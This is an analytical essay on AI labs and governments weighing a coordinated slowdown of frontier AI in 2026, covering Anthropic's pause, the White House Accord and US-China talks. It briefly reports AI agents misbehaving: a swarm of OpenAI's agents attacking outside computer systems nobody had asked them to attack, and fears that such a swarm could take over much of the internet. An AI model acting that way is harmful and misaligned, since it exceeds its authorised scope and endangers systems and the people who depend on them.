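Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both spoke in favour of a joint slowdown at Davos in January 2026, but they saw different obstacles to it. Amodei saw much more rivalry between the United States and China than between the two companies. He said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work something out.

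Hassabis said in the same month that China might be only months behind, though it had yet to show that it could go beyond the American frontier.

In June, Anthropic again said that a pause would need all the leading laboratories to take part and a credible way to check that they had slowed down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company meant it and added that "Elon Musk would never slow down". An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that Anthropic's call got a cooler reception than the company expected.

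Over the summer, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and they asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes an emerging agreement that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no laboratory could risk going first.

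Anthropic then did slow down first, to a limited extent. Nolan (2026) reported on 2 September, in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the company had stopped some of its training. Ten days later, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His two reasons are that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

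His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

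Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. He also writes that coordinated pacing would let the companies keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead. This is the position of someone who believes that he and his country are ahead, because a slowdown that preserves everyone's position benefits the leader most.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting a company in Anthropic's position decide how fast everyone goes, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

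However, competitors that were behind also liked the idea of a slowdown. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that other company heads supported it, and Karpf names Sam Altman and Elon Musk. A laggard can support a slowdown because it might use the time to catch up, so statements of support from both leaders and laggards tell us little about what either believed. Musk also gave up nothing by replying as he did, because nobody had yet asked him to stop anything.

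Actions that involve a sacrifice are more useful evidence. Anthropic's pause delayed its own work, and OpenAI gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. The next day Altman told a television interviewer that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

Both companies were at or near the front when they did this, which fits the prediction that leaders can be more careful. But they were also nearly level, and in most of the models where luck plays little part, competitors take the least care when they are level. A better explanation is probably that the summer's incidents made both companies think a disaster would be worse. In the earlier calculation, a worse disaster raises the leader's safety even if the gap stays the same. The timing supports this, since both companies became more cautious within the same few weeks, soon after the incidents,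 while their positions hardly changed.

OpenAI seems to have acted quite differently before the incidents. On the day of Altman's interview, the New York Times reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began to attack outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Altman also said he would delay OpenAI's public offering until the company could make confident decisions about safety. But it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so it was not planning to leave the race.

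### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to have internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. All of this is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding".

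As Gan's analysis implies, the Accord does little about the race because it doesn't limit speed. This may be why everyone could sign it. OpenAI had just said it had overtaken Anthropic, Google was about to release the model that brought it close to both, and Meta and xAI had low safety ratings. None had to give up its position in the race or reveal its progress. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the companies were already doing some of what they promised.

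The signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu, while Sacks wrote that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. The vice president presented it as proof that working with AI companies was better than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The audits could still matter later, because auditors who already know each company could check whether it had slowed down, much as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. But the Accord does not currently include a slowdown for them to check.

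By November Amodei wanted a law requiring risk assessments, tests, embedded evaluators and speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development entirely (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026). He admits that Anthropic's strategy contains a conflict, because leading gives a company more influence over how others behave but also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has at times given up revenue and large parts of its lead for its mission.

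In the same month, Anthropic released a model that set a new record on Epoch's index, scoring higher than Epoch's researchers would have predicted from the trend. Amodei could answer that pacing never meant stopping, and that progress would still seem fast. But a rival that saw only the scores would find it hard to believe Anthropic had slowed down, and might decide not to slow down either.

### Washington and Beijing

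US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

According to Rugaber and colleagues, Trump told reporters why he had not wanted to go further: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading". Heads of government rarely link their beliefs about a race so openly to a refusal to cooperate.

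This roughly matches Stafford and Trager's model, in which a leader that is far ahead refuses a pact. Such a leader can still accept a channel for incidents, because the channel preserves its advantage and reduces a danger to both sides.

The measured gap of a few months doesn't obviously justify such confidence. If Trump overestimates the American lead, he may be turning down a deal he would otherwise want. He may also have been exaggerating for a domestic audience, in which case his actual view could be closer to Sacks's in 2025.

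Amodei welcomed the channel and in November still wanted the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its controls on chips. He was in effect asking the laggard to accept limits and a permanent disadvantage in return for a lower risk of disaster. But in Stafford and Trager's pact, the leader steadily shares knowledge with the laggard in return for its restraint. China might accept Amodei's less favorable terms if it feared a disaster enough. The Soviet Union was well behind in missiles when it agreed to limit nuclear tests in 1963, after the scare of the Cuban missile crisis.

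China's leaders have not said publicly where they think China stands in the AI race. In July 2025 their premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. A country would want this if it worried about the dangers of AI, but also if it hoped to restrain a rival it couldn't catch. The views of Lin and Tang are the nearest thing to evidence of what the government thinks, but they are company researchers and may not speak for it.

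### The missing case

Nobody running a leading AI developer or a major government has said that the race is lost and then acted as if it were. Chaillan and Huang made similar claims, but Chaillan wanted his country to try harder and Huang wanted to sell more chips. The companies that did give up were small and left quietly. The record is therefore a poor test of what a powerful competitor does once it believes it has lost.

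The behavior of AI companies so far is better evidence of what competitors do when they are slightly behind than of what they do when they think the race is lost. Google hurried in 2023, and OpenAI did the same under its "code red" in December 2025. Chinese developers, which are further behind, released capable models with few safeguards. All of these companies expected to have another chance to catch up.

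No American company has had a lead long enough to show what it would do with one. Anthropic's ten-week lead in November may be the longest clear lead of the year on Epoch's index, and a single launch by OpenAI or Google could end it. The American government is the only leader in this race that describes itself as comfortably ahead, and it has used its lead to argue for continuing at full speed.
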